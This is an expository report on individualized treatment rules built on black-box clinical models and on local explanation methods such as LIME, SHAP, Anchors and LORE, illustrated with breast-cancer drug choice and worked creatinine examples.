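# Locally interpretable treatment rules for black-box clinical models

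## What is an individualized treatment rule, and why would one need explaining?

An individualized treatment rule is a function that takes a patient's characteristics and returns a recommended treatment. Statisticians build such rules from clinical trials and medical records, often using black-box models, which are predictive models whose workings a person cannot follow, such as neural networks or large ensembles of trees. A rule built on such a model can recommend a treatment for every patient without giving a reason the doctor can check. Local explanation methods try to provide one by fitting a simple model around one patient at a time.

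After surgery, women whose breast tumours have hormone receptors usually take a drug against oestrogen for about five years. Tamoxifen blocks the oestrogen receptor, while an aromatase inhibitor such as letrozole lowers the amount of oestrogen the body makes. Regan, Leyland-Jones and colleagues (2012), in *CYP2D6 Genotype and Tamoxifen Response in Postmenopausal Women with Endocrine-Responsive Breast Cancer*, note that postmenopausal women survived better on letrozole than on tamoxifen in a large randomized trial. But tamoxifen, they add, remains reasonable for some women, such as those at lower risk of recurrence or those for whom an aromatase inhibitor's side effects are a serious concern. The drug that works better on average may not be the right one for a particular woman, so a treatment rule has to take individual patients into account. Khadem Charvadeh, Panageas and Chen (2026), in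 *Locally Interpretable Individualized Treatment Rules for Black-Box Decision Models*, studied this choice using the records of 1,819 women, of whom 445 had started tamoxifen and 1,374 an aromatase inhibitor. They asked which drug would raise a particular liver enzyme less in each woman's blood, since a raised level is a sign of liver damage.

### From a prediction to a recommendation

Write x for what the clinic knows about a woman before treatment (her age, her blood tests, the stage of her tumour) and t for the drug, with t = 1 for tamoxifen and t = 0 for an aromatase inhibitor. An outcome model f(x, t) predicts her outcome from both. If larger outcomes are better, the recommendation follows from the treatment contrast,

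f(x, 1) − f(x, 0),

the difference between her predicted outcomes under the two drugs. A positive contrast means tamoxifen, a negative one an aromatase inhibitor. Suppose the model puts her chance of ten years without recurrence at 85% on tamoxifen and 88% on an aromatase inhibitor. The contrast is −3 points and the rule returns the aromatase inhibitor. A model that put the chances at 60% and 63% would lead to the same advice, even though it is 25 points gloomier about her future.

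A rule as a whole is judged by its value, the average outcome to expect if clinicians treated every patient as the rule recommends. Individualizing is worthwhile only if the rule has a better value than every rule that gives all patients the same treatment. *Optimizing Allocation to Telehealth and In-Person Prolonged Exposure for Women Veterans* learned a rule that assigns women with military sexual trauma to psychotherapy either in person or by telehealth. It then compared the rule's value, measured by symptom scores six months later, with the values of treating everyone in person and treating everyone by telehealth.

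Nobody can observe the value of a new rule in old data, because each patient took only one treatment and it was often not the one the rule would pick. Qian and Murphy (2011), in *Performance guarantees for individualized treatment rules*, write it in a form that data can estimate. For a rule d, with outcome Y, treatment received T and characteristics X,

V(d) = E[ 1{T = d(X)} · Y / p(T | X) ].

The indicator 1{T = d(X)} keeps only the patients who received the treatment the rule recommends. Dividing by p(T | X), the probability that a patient with characteristics X received treatment T, compensates for the patients the indicator drops. If women with certain characteristics had a one in four chance of getting tamoxifen, each of them who got it counts as four patients.

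### Prognostic and tailoring variables

Patient characteristics enter the outcome model in two ways, and only one of them matters for the choice. Take a deliberately simple model:

f(x, t) = b₀ + b₁ · (tumour size) + [c₀ + c₁ · (enzyme activity)] · t.

Subtracting the outcome at t = 0 from the outcome at t = 1 leaves c₀ + c₁ · (enzyme activity). Tumour size cancels because, in this model, a large tumour worsens the outlook by the same amount on either drug. A variable that shifts the outcome equally under every treatment is called a prognostic variable. Enzyme activity is a tailoring variable, which means it changes how much better one treatment is than another.

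The enzyme here is CYP2D6, which converts tamoxifen into its active form, endoxifen. Aromatase inhibitors do not need it for activation, so it is a natural candidate for tailoring. *the relationship between the cyp2d6 polymorphisms and tamoxifen*, an analysis of 778 women, shows the pattern one would look for. On tamoxifen, women with two copies of one variant of the gene had a five-year disease-free survival of 54.9%, against 70.9% for the rest. On aromatase inhibitors the same variant made no significant difference. (The paper calls the genotype a "prognostic marker", as medical papers often do. By the definitions above the pattern is that of a tailoring variable.)

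A tailoring variable changes a decision only if it can flip the sign of the contrast. If the aromatase inhibitor is better at every level of enzyme activity, the level affects the size of the drug's advantage but not which drug the doctor should choose. Whether a variable counts as a tailoring variable also depends on the scale of the contrast. Suppose a large tumour doubles the risk of relapse on both drugs, from 10% to 20% on one and from 8% to 16% on the other. The ratio between the risks stays the same, but the difference grows from 2 percentage points to 4, so tumour size is a tailoring variable when the contrast is a difference but not when it is a ratio.

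### Two ways to learn a rule

The first way, which statisticians call Q-learning, is to model the outcome and choose the treatment with the better prediction. A close relative, A-learning, models only the contrast between treatments and uses its sign, as *Optimal individualized decision rules from a multi-arm trial* explains, so it needs no model of the prognostic part. With Q-learning, good prediction leads to good decisions. Qian and Murphy show that when every treatment has probability at least 1/S for every patient, the value a rule loses against the best possible rule is at most 2√(S · e), where e is the model's excess prediction error over the true outcome function.

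A model that predicts outcomes fairly well may still give a poor treatment rule, because least squares fits the outcome as closely as possible, while the best choice depends only on the sign of the difference between treatments. In an example from Qian and Murphy, each patient has one characteristic x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and can receive treatment 1 or −1. Treatment 1 is at least as good for everybody, by an amount proportional to (x − 1/3)². Suppose we fit a model in which the treatment effect is a straight line in x. Such a model can produce the right rule, since a constant positive effect would give everyone treatment 1. But the true effect is so large at the left end that the best-fitting line slopes down steeply and crosses zero at x = 2/3. The resulting rule gives the worse treatment to the sixth of patients beyond that point, and its value falls from 4/9 to 29/81, a loss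 of about a fifth.

The second way skips the outcome model and searches directly for the rule with the highest value. Outcome-weighted learning, the best-known method of this kind, turns the search into a classification problem. In the form given in *Contrast weighted learning for robust optimal treatment rule estimation*, the algorithm looks for the rule d that makes the sum of

1{Tᵢ ≠ d(Xᵢ)} · Yᵢ / p(Tᵢ | Xᵢ)

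over all patients i as small as possible. Each patient who did well on her treatment is an argument for giving that treatment to patients like her, and a rule that disagrees pays a penalty in proportion to how well she did. The indicator makes this sum jump about as the rule changes, so in practice, as *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* describes, the method replaces it with a smoother penalty borrowed from support vector machines.

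Outcome-weighted learning doesn't use an outcome model, so it avoids the errors a wrong one would cause. But as Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues point out, it has higher variance, so a different sample of patients could give a noticeably different rule. The weights are part of the reason. A woman who received a drug that only one in twenty similar patients received counts twenty times, and a few such women can move the boundary. In a randomized trial, the design sets these treatment probabilities, but with ordinary records they have to be estimated. Negative outcomes are also a problem because they turn the penalty for disagreement into a reward. *FairITR* (2026) lists later variants that fix several of these weaknesses, including residual weighted learning for negative outcomes.

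A local surrogate is a simple model fitted around one patient to approximate another model's predictions, so from here on this report focuses mainly on the outcome model f.

### What the records must satisfy

A randomized trial assigns treatment by chance, so a patient's treatment doesn't depend on her prospects. In ordinary records, doctors chose the drugs, and a difference in outcomes between two groups of women may reflect the doctors' reasons for choosing them. To read f(x, 1) − f(x, 0) as the effect of choosing one drug over the other, an analyst has to make three assumptions.

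- Consistency: the outcome on record for a woman who took a drug is the outcome she would have had if the rule had assigned her that drug.
- No unmeasured confounding: among women with the same recorded characteristics, nothing else influenced both the choice of drug and the outcome.
- Overlap, also called positivity: women of every kind had a real chance of receiving each drug.

The formula for value requires overlap because it divides by the probability of treatment. Analysts can use the data to check for poor overlap, at least partly, but not to detect an unmeasured confounder. A model trained on data with such a confounder may predict recorded outcomes very well and still recommend the wrong drug.

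### Why anyone uses a model they cannot read

The usual argument for flexible models is that biological relationships can be nonlinear. Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues illustrate this with the gene CYP2D6, drawing on *CYP2D6 Genotype Predicts Tamoxifen Discontinuation and Prognosis in Patients With Breast Cancer* (He, Grassmann and colleagues, 2019). He, Grassmann and colleagues followed 1,309 Swedish women on tamoxifen for a median of about ten years and grouped them by genotype. The table gives the hazard ratios, which compare each group's rate of death from breast cancer with that of normal metabolizers.

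| CYP2D6 metabolizer status | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2.59 | 1.01 to 6.67 |
| Intermediate | 1.48 | 0.72 to 3.05 |
| Normal | 1 (reference) | |
| Ultrarapid | 4.52 | 1.42 to 14.37 |

Mortality follows a U shape, high at both low and high enzyme activity. A model with a single straight-line term for enzyme activity cannot represent that. The two arms of the U pull the slope in opposite directions, so the fitted line is close to flat.

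The two arms probably have different causes. Poor metabolizers make too little endoxifen. Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues suggest that ultrarapid metabolizers may also end up with too little, but He and colleagues describe levels well above the accepted therapeutic minimum in these women. They also observed that 18.8% of ultrarapid metabolizers stopped taking tamoxifen within six months, compared with 6.7% of normal metabolizers, and that more of them took drugs for nausea, anxiety and hot flushes.

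The evidence for the U is weaker than its use as a textbook example suggests. Only 3.7% of the women, about 48, were ultrarapid metabolizers, and He and colleagues ask for confirmation in another cohort. Thorén, Lindh and colleagues (2025), in *CYP2D6 genotype and outcome in tamoxifen treated early breast cancer*, found no significant association between CYP2D6 activity and either recurrence or breast cancer mortality in 1,103 Swedish patients. Their main analysis entered enzyme activity as one continuous term, which would miss a U. They also found no association when they compared separate activity groups, but there were only 49 breast cancer deaths. In the randomized trial, Regan and colleagues found no link between metabolizer status and recurrence on either drug, though they had no separate ultrarapid group. In contrast, *Clinical and pharmacogenomic predictors of survival in tamoxifen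 treated breast cancer* reports sharply higher mortality among carriers of an inactive form of the gene, based on only 303 genotyped women. The U is best used as an example of a shape a model should be able to learn, not as a guide to prescribing.

This finding is also not enough to give a treatment rule. Every woman in the study by He and colleagues took tamoxifen, and the study excluded those who switched to an aromatase inhibitor, so the U-shaped curve describes only f(x, 1). The contrast also depends on f(x, 0) and may have a different shape. According to OncLive's *CYP2D6 genotype linked with suboptimal outcomes in breast cancer*, He said the next phase of the research would make that comparison for ultrarapid metabolizers.

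A single U-shaped relationship doesn't require a neural network either. He and colleagues captured it with four categories in a standard survival model. Flexible models are more useful when there are dozens of variables and nobody knows beforehand which have nonlinear effects or which matter only in combination. In the liver enzyme data, Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues report that a neural network explained 91% of the variation in outcomes among held-out patients, against 78% for a linear model. This improvement in predicting the outcome doesn't by itself establish an improvement in predicting the contrast.

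The analyst gives up legibility. Chiu (2025), in *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*, observes that estimates of how a treatment effect varies with patient characteristics can involve so many dimensions that they have little direct use. But simple, readable rules may miss how the variables depend on one another.

### Global and local explanations

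A global explanation describes the whole model, for example by ranking the variables by importance or plotting the average prediction as one variable changes. A local explanation describes the model's behaviour near one patient. If a model has learned the U, it predicts better outcomes on tamoxifen as CYP2D6 activity rises near a poor metabolizer, but worse outcomes as it rises near an ultrarapid metabolizer. A global summary that reports one average slope may put it close to zero, so the enzyme would seem hardly to matter even though it affects the predictions for both women.

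Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues go further and call conventional treatment rules "one-size-fits-all" because a single formula covers every patient. That criticism is fair for readable formulas but less fair for rules in general, since their own neural network is also one function that applies to everybody. In a local method, the function stays the same and its simple description changes from patient to patient.

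A clinician might want an explanation of a treatment recommendation to help catch errors. Suppose someone enters a bilirubin result of 17 micromoles per litre into a system that expects milligrams per decilitre, in which the correct value is about 1. The recommendation alone would not reveal the mistake, but an explanation showing that bilirubin outweighed everything else would send the doctor back to the chart. Patients are also entitled to ask why they should take one drug rather than another, and an explanation based on their own liver tests gives them reasons they can question, which the computer's recommendation alone does not.

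An explanation can also help a doctor decide whether to follow the advice at all. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which transparent algorithms helped experts both to accept accurate recommendations and to reject inaccurate ones. This use demands more than the others. An explanation that tracks what the model did is enough to catch a mistyped bilirubin value, but to know whether to prescribe the drug, the doctor also needs reason to think the model is right about the treatment contrast.

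## How does a local surrogate explain one patient's prediction?

A model that curves in complicated ways across all patients may still be close to a straight line near any one of them. A local surrogate approximates the model with that line, whose slope a person can read. The best-known way to build a surrogate is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME is model-agnostic because it only needs to send inputs to the model and collect its outputs, so it works the same way on a neural network as on an ensemble of trees.

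Holding the treatment fixed turns the outcome model f(x, t) into a function f(x) of the patient alone, which is the kind of function LIME was designed to explain. Explaining the contrast between two treatments raises additional problems, which the next section covers.

### The LIME algorithm

1. Perturb: make many altered copies of the patient's record, changing some values and keeping others.
2. Query: run the black-box model on every copy z and store its prediction f(z).
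3. Weight: give each copy a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the patient.
4. Fit: run a weighted linear regression that predicts f(z) from a handful of features.
5. Read: present the coefficients of that regression as the explanation.

These steps don't use the patient's real outcome. The surrogate is trained only on the model's predictions, so it also reproduces the model's mistakes.

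In symbols, the explanation for a patient x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

- f is the black-box model.
- G is a family of models simple enough to read, here linear models, and g is one candidate from it.
- π_x(z) is the weight of a copy z. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and the width σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
- L(f, g, π_x) measures how badly g reproduces f near the patient.
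- Ω(g) measures how complicated g is, for example by how many features have a coefficient other than zero.

For linear surrogates the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over the copies,

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where z′ is a simplified version of z that a person can understand. In a text it might record only which words are present. The two terms of the objective pull against each other, because a surrogate with more features can follow the model more closely but is harder to read.

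In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of features at K by setting Ω to zero for models with up to K features and to infinity for larger ones. Finding the best K features takes too much computation, so they picked K features with the lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then refit those K by weighted least squares. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest took under three seconds on a laptop.

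A local surrogate can expose a model that makes correct predictions for bad reasons. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The paper also cites a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the outcome. A reader would easily notice an ID number at the top of a list of reasons, but could not detect the problem from the accuracy figure.

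### One patient, three slopes

"Near the patient" is vague, and how it is defined has a large effect on the explanation. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, so its level rises when they fail. Suppose a model predicts the following risks of a bad outcome, with everything else about the patient held fixed.

| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
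| Predicted risk | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The patient is at 1.5. Take the nearest three points, with weight 1 on the patient's own level and 0.5 on each neighbour. The weighted mean of creatinine is 1.5, and the slope of the best line is

[0.5 · (−0.5) · 0.10 + 0.5 · (0.5) · 0.20] / [0.5 · 0.25 + 0.5 · 0.25] = 0.025 / 0.25 = 0.10 per mg/dL.

If all five points get equal weight instead, the slope is 0.665/2.5, or about 0.27, for the same patient and model. LIME's exponential weights with a width of 0.6 mg/dL give a slope between that and the earlier one. They give the two neighbours the same 0.5 as before but leave a little weight on the far points, enough to change the slope noticeably.

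| Neighbourhood | Slope per mg/dL | Surrogate's risk at 1.5 (model: 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest three points, weights 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.135 |
| All five, exponential weights, width 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.140 |
| All five, equal weights | 0.27 | 0.161 |

These fits are all calculated correctly. The slope of 0.27 is a fair summary of the model between 1.0 and 3.0, but it is a poor guide to this patient. A doctor who relied on it would expect the predicted risk to rise by 13 points if creatinine went from 1.5 to 2.0, when the model's prediction rises by 8. Even the narrowest fit, with a slope of 0.10, averages a slope of 0.04 just below the patient's value and 0.16 just above it, so it misses the fact that the curve starts to steepen there.

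An explanation that reports a slope without its neighbourhood is therefore incomplete. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue more generally that every method that assigns a number to each feature relies on assumptions, and that studies should report those assumptions alongside the numbers.

### What the software does with a table

Clinical records are mostly tables of numbers, and for these the standard LIME software fits the surrogate to binned values, which the five steps above don't suggest. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyzes the default code mathematically. The program first cuts each variable into four bins at its quartiles. To make a synthetic patient, it picks a bin at random for each variable separately and draws a value inside that bin. The surrogate's input for each variable is 1 if the value falls in the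 same bin as the real patient's and 0 if it doesn't. The synthetic patient's weight is exp(−k/2ν²), where k is the number of variables whose values fall outside the real patient's bins and ν is the width.

A coefficient from the default version compares synthetic patients inside a bin with those outside it, so it isn't a slope. If a quarter of patients have creatinine above 1.3, the output for our patient might read "creatinine > 1.3: +0.08". The 0.08 doesn't measure how the prediction changes as creatinine rises from 1.5 to 1.6. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) notes that binning loses the obvious link with the function's gradient, its rate of change at the patient's own values.

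Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's explanation depends only on which bins the patient falls into. Apart from sampling noise, a second patient at 3.0 mg/dL who shares every other bin with the first gets the same explanation, although the model predicts 0.12 for one and 0.60 for the other. A patient who moves from 1.29 to 1.31 mg/dL crosses a bin boundary and may get a completely different explanation.

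The sampling is also less local than the name suggests. With ten variables and four bins each, a synthetic patient shares on average two and a half bins with the real one, and only about one in a million shares all ten. The synthetic patients come from all over the data, so only the weights make the fit local.

Garreau and von Luxburg show that when the black box is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones, and features the model ignores get a weight of zero, up to sampling noise. But they also find misleading artefacts when the model is a decision tree, and kernel widths at which a coefficient cancels to zero. Other implementations of LIME bin the features differently or not at all, so two hospitals that both report "LIME explanations" may be reporting different quantities.

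### Fitting the surrogate to real patients

The default sampler treats each variable separately, so it can generate patients who couldn't exist. For example, laboratories calculate the kidneys' estimated filtration rate from creatinine, yet the sampler may combine a very high creatinine with a normal filtration rate. The model will still produce a prediction for such a record, and the surrogate is trained on that prediction even though nothing in the model's training data constrains it.

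LIMIS fits the surrogate to real cases from the training data. Yoon, Arık and Pfister (2019) presented it under an earlier name, *RL-LIM*. The method first replaces every training patient's actual outcome with the black box's prediction. It then trains a second neural network, the weight estimator, which takes the patient to be explained and one training patient as input and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how much that training patient should count. For a new patient, LIMIS computes these weights for everyone in the training set and fits a linear model or a shallow tree to the weighted cases.

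The weight estimator learns by trial and error which training patients to select, so nobody has to choose a distance or a width. In each trial, it selects some patients, the program fits a surrogate to them, and the estimator gets a better score the closer the surrogate's prediction is to the black box's. A penalty λ on the number of patients selected keeps the set small. A small set is preferable because a simple model has little capacity, and fitting it to many dissimilar cases at once wastes that capacity.

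There are two costs. A clinician can see which earlier patients an explanation rests on, but a neural network picked them, so the reason for the choice is itself opaque. And the score checks agreement only at the patient's own point. In the creatinine example, a line through the cases at 1.0 and 1.5 matches the model exactly at 1.5 and has a slope of 0.04. A line through the cases at 1.5 and 3.0 also matches exactly at 1.5, with a slope of 0.32. The score can't tell them apart for this patient, even though they would leave a doctor with very different ideas of how much creatinine matters. (How to measure fidelity properly, and how to sample better, is the subject of a later section.)

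### Dividing up a prediction with SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) often appears next to LIME in the same software and with a similar bar chart, so it is easy to read the two in the same way. They measure different things. LIME's surrogate describes how the prediction varies around the patient. SHAP starts from a baseline, usually the average prediction over some reference group, and divides the distance between that baseline and the patient's prediction among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, require the parts to add up exactly:

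f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M,

where φ₀ is the baseline, φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, and M is the number of features.

To find the contributions, reveal the patient's features one at a time and note how the expected prediction moves. Say the baseline risk is 10%. Learning the patient's creatinine raises it to 16%, and learning her age as well raises it to 24%. In that order creatinine gets 6 points and age gets 8. But if age alone would have raised the risk only to 12%, then revealing age first gives age 2 points and creatinine 12. SHAP averages over the orders, so creatinine gets 9 and age gets 5, and together they make up the full 14. For any number of features the formula is

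φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The idea comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee show that no other additive division satisfies three conditions at once. The parts must sum to the prediction, absent features must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

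SHAP contributions can sum exactly without capturing the model's behaviour around the patient. In the creatinine model, suppose the reference group contains the five levels in equal numbers, so the baseline is the average risk, 0.294. Creatinine is the only feature, so it receives the whole difference between the patient's predicted risk and the baseline. For the patient at 1.5, that is 0.12 − 0.294 = −0.174. The contribution is negative because this patient's creatinine is low compared with the group's, yet the model's risk rises with creatinine at every point in the table. A reader who took −0.174 for a slope would get even the direction wrong. The contribution also depends on the reference group. With only the three lowest levels in the group, the baseline is 0.14 and the contribution shrinks to −0.02.

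For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give each feature's contribution as its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the mean. Creatinine therefore contributes zero for a patient with average creatinine, however large its coefficient is.

SHAP values can also come from a weighted regression, which adds to the confusion with LIME, but the weights are quite different. In the Kernel SHAP version, a sample's weight depends on how many of the patient's values it keeps, and the weights are symmetric. With four features, a sample that keeps one or three of the patient's values has weight 0.25, and one that keeps two has 0.125. LIME would give the sample that keeps only one value the least weight of the three, because it is furthest from the patient.

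An analyst also has to decide how to treat a feature as unknown. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacing it with values from the reference group, regardless of the patient's other values, and averaging over people who resemble the patient on the known features. The two methods agree only when the features are independent, and clinical measurements seldom are. The first method creates impossible patients, as the tabular LIME sampler does, while the second requires estimates of how every measurement depends on the others.

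*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) tested how well such numbers predict what a model would do if a feature changed. On neural networks trained on real data, SHAP and a related method called Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing at finding a change that would alter the prediction (called recourse) and at spotting features the model should not be using. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method the study compared was close to guessing on images.

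Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, applied SHAP and LIME to a random forest's prediction for one patient in a heart disease dataset of 1,189 records. In the SHAP explanation, the patient's predicted risk was about 19 percentage points below the average. Chest pain type lowered it most (−0.15), while the slope of the ST segment, a part of the electrocardiogram, raised it (+0.14). The ST slope also raised the risk in the LIME explanation (+0.19), but the largest downward contribution was the absence of chest pain on exercise (−0.13), and chest pain type contributed only −0.02. A cardiologist's understanding of why the prediction was low would therefore depend on which chart they saw. Such disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations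 of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Rules instead of coefficients

A linear surrogate doesn't specify the range over which it applies. If the slope is 0.10 at a creatinine of 1.5, a doctor can't tell from the output whether it still applies at 2.2. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who also built LIME, call this problem unclear coverage in *Anchors* (2018). They replaced the coefficients with an anchor, an if-then rule whose conditions almost guarantee the model's decision whatever the values of the other features.

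Two numbers describe an anchor A. Its precision is the probability that the model makes the same decision for a random case that meets the conditions as it did for the patient,

prec(A) = E[ 1{f(z) = f(x)} | A holds for z ],

and its coverage is the share of all cases that meet the conditions. Suppose a clinic labels any predicted risk above 0.30 "high". The patient at 1.5 is then low-risk. If the five creatinine levels are equally common, the rule "creatinine at most 2.0" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 60%. Loosening it to "at most 2.5" raises the coverage to 80% but lets in the risk of 0.45, so precision drops to 75%. Ribeiro and colleagues set the required precision at 95%, which the first rule meets and the second doesn't.

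The search starts from an empty rule that covers everyone and adds one condition at a time, always the one that gives the rule the highest estimated precision. The program estimates precision by sampling cases that meet the rule's conditions and running the model on them, and it draws most of its samples for the candidates whose precision is hardest to tell apart. It stops when a rule meets the target precision with high enough confidence. For tabular data, the samples keep the values that the rule fixes and take the other values from real data.

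For a model of loan defaults, anchor rules were as short as "credit score at most 649: bad loan". Rules for applicants with middling scores also needed a condition on loan size. A case near the model's decision boundary tends to need a longer rule that covers fewer people. Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, found the same trade-off on four healthcare datasets, where stricter precision thresholds reduced the anchors' coverage. This is awkward in medicine because doctors most want explanations for borderline patients.

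An anchor is only a sufficient condition, so a patient who fails it may still get the same decision. It also doesn't show what would reverse the decision. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations), which returns one rule for the model's decision and a set of counterfactual rules describing the smallest changes that would lead to the opposite one.

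LORE builds its neighbourhood with a genetic algorithm. It starts with identical copies of the case and, over ten generations, swaps values between copies, randomly changes other values, and keeps the copies that score best. Copies score higher for being close to the original and for receiving the target decision. The algorithm runs once with the original's decision as the target and once with the opposite decision, so the neighbourhood contains plenty of both. Random sampling around a patient far from the decision boundary might produce almost no cases with the opposite decision, and a surrogate can't learn where the decision changes without examples of both.

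The method then fits a decision tree to these cases. In an example from Guidotti and colleagues, a model denies a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. His branch of the tree gives the rule that clerks aged 25 or younger with an income of at most 900 are denied. The method then keeps the branches ending in "grant" that require the fewest changes to his case. There are two here, one requiring an income above 900 and the other a different job.

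These rules hold for the tree, and whether they also hold for the black box depends on how well the tree copies it. A rule may also not be useful. Guidotti and colleagues point out that nobody can act on a rule that requires a lower age.

### What a coefficient means

If LIME, run without bins, returns a coefficient of 0.10 per mg/dL for creatinine, then among cases near this patient the model's predicted risk rises by about 10 percentage points for each extra mg/dL, with the other features in the surrogate held fixed. The coefficient describes the model's output, averaged over a chosen neighbourhood.

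The size of a coefficient depends on the feature's units. A hospital that records creatinine in micromoles per litre would see a coefficient of about 0.001 for the same model and patient, because 1 mg/dL is about 88 micromoles per litre. Ranking features by their raw coefficients is therefore meaningless unless the program has first put the features on a common scale. The model may also use features that are missing from the list. A cap of five features excludes the sixth, however close it came to being included, and if two measurements carry much the same information, the lasso may keep one and drop the other.

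The 0.10 describes the model's prediction, but it is easily misread as the benefit of lowering the patient's creatinine. Muscles produce creatinine, so a patient who loses muscle in hospital can show a falling level even though his kidneys are no better. The model would predict a lower risk for him, and the surrogate would describe that prediction correctly, but he would not be safer. Padmanabhan and colleagues caution that both LIME and SHAP describe associations the model has learned, not causes. Sarpong and Commey call confusing the two a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

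A local surrogate can describe a model accurately and still mislead a doctor about the disease. Garreau and von Luxburg recount a well-known pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients who also had asthma. The likely reason is that hospitals treated asthmatic patients faster and more aggressively, and the model learned from their good outcomes without accounting for the extra care. A local surrogate for one of those patients would accurately reflect the model by giving asthma a negative coefficient. A doctor who took that coefficient as a fact about asthma might give the patient lower priority for treatment.

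## What must be explained when the output is a treatment choice?

A doctor choosing between giving a treatment and withholding it needs to know why the model prefers one option. An explanation of the patient's predicted outcome may not contain the answer. Take a model that predicts a health score, where higher is better:

outcome = 80 − 0.5 · age + t · (4 − 5c).

Here t is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it, and c is how far the patient's creatinine lies above normal, in mg/dL. For a 70-year-old, the age term takes 35 points off the score with or without the treatment, so it cancels and the treatment contrast is 4 − 5c. At any age, the treatment helps when c is below 0.8 and harms when c is above 0.8.

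Suppose the patient is 70 and has c = 1. The model predicts 44 with the treatment and 45 without it, so the recommendation is not to treat. The table shows the SHAP values, computed using a reference group with a mean age of 50 and a mean c of 0.2.

| What SHAP explains | Reference group | Age | Creatinine | This patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome with treatment | 58 | −10 | −4 | 44 |
| Outcome without treatment | 55 | −10 | 0 | 45 |
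| Treatment contrast | 3 | 0 | −4 | −1 |

Age comes first in both explanations of the outcome but is absent from the explanation of the contrast. The explanation of the untreated outcome leaves out creatinine, the only variable that could change the advice.

The bottom row is the top row minus the middle one. Shapley values always subtract this way if both explanations use the same reference group, so a reader could work out the explanation of the treatment choice from two outcome charts. With LIME, the subtraction works only if both surrogates use the same synthetic patients, weights and features. If LIME selects the five strongest features for each outcome separately, prognostic variables may fill both lists and leave out the tailoring variable.

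### The form of a local treatment rule

With two options, we can split any outcome model exactly into a part without treatment and a part that treatment adds:

f(x, t) = f(x, 0) + t · [f(x, 1) − f(x, 0)].

The bracket is the treatment contrast. It may curve in complicated ways across all patients, but near one patient a linear function can approximate it. Writing m(x) for the prognostic part gives the local model

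g(x, t) = m(x) + t · (ψ₀ + ψ₁x₁ + … + ψₚxₚ).

The products of t with the patient's characteristics are interaction terms, and the characteristics in them are the tailoring variables. Choosing a treatment means comparing g(x, 1) with g(x, 0). The prognostic part cancels, which leaves the rule "treat if ψ₀ + ψ₁x₁ + … + ψₚxₚ is positive". In the example, ψ₀ is 4 and creatinine's coefficient is −5. Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues build their LI-ITR method, described in a later section, on local models of this form.

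A surrogate without interaction terms can't explain a treatment choice. If LIME treats t like any other feature, the treatment gets a single coefficient, and the surrogate's contrast is the same for everyone in the neighbourhood. For synthetic patients spread evenly between c = 0.5 and c = 1.5, that coefficient would be about −1. This is the right contrast for our patient, but the surrogate doesn't link it to her creatinine.

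### Why the prognostic part can stay opaque

Since m(x) cancels, it can be an uninterpretable neural network. Statisticians relied on this cancellation before anyone used it for explanations. It is the basis of A-learning (*Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, 2012). *A single-index model with a surface-link for optimizing individualized dose rules* (2020) also leaves the prognostic part unspecified. It requires the interaction part to average to zero over the doses for every patient, so the two parts can be fitted separately. *A constrained sparse additive model for treatment effect-modifier selection* (2020) uses the same condition to select tailoring variables.

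This condition also changes what the prognostic coefficients mean. If half of all patients receive the treatment, whatever their characteristics, our example becomes

outcome = 82 − 0.5 · age − 2.5c + (t − 0.5) · (4 − 5c).

The predictions and the contrast are the same as before, but creatinine now has a prognostic coefficient of −2.5 where it previously had none. This coefficient reflects only a convention for writing the model, so it gives a doctor no reason for or against treatment.

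The analyst still has to model the prognostic variables correctly when estimating the contrast from ordinary clinical records. A confounder can cancel out of the contrast, as a simulation in *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) illustrates, so its absence from the explanation does not justify dropping it from the model.

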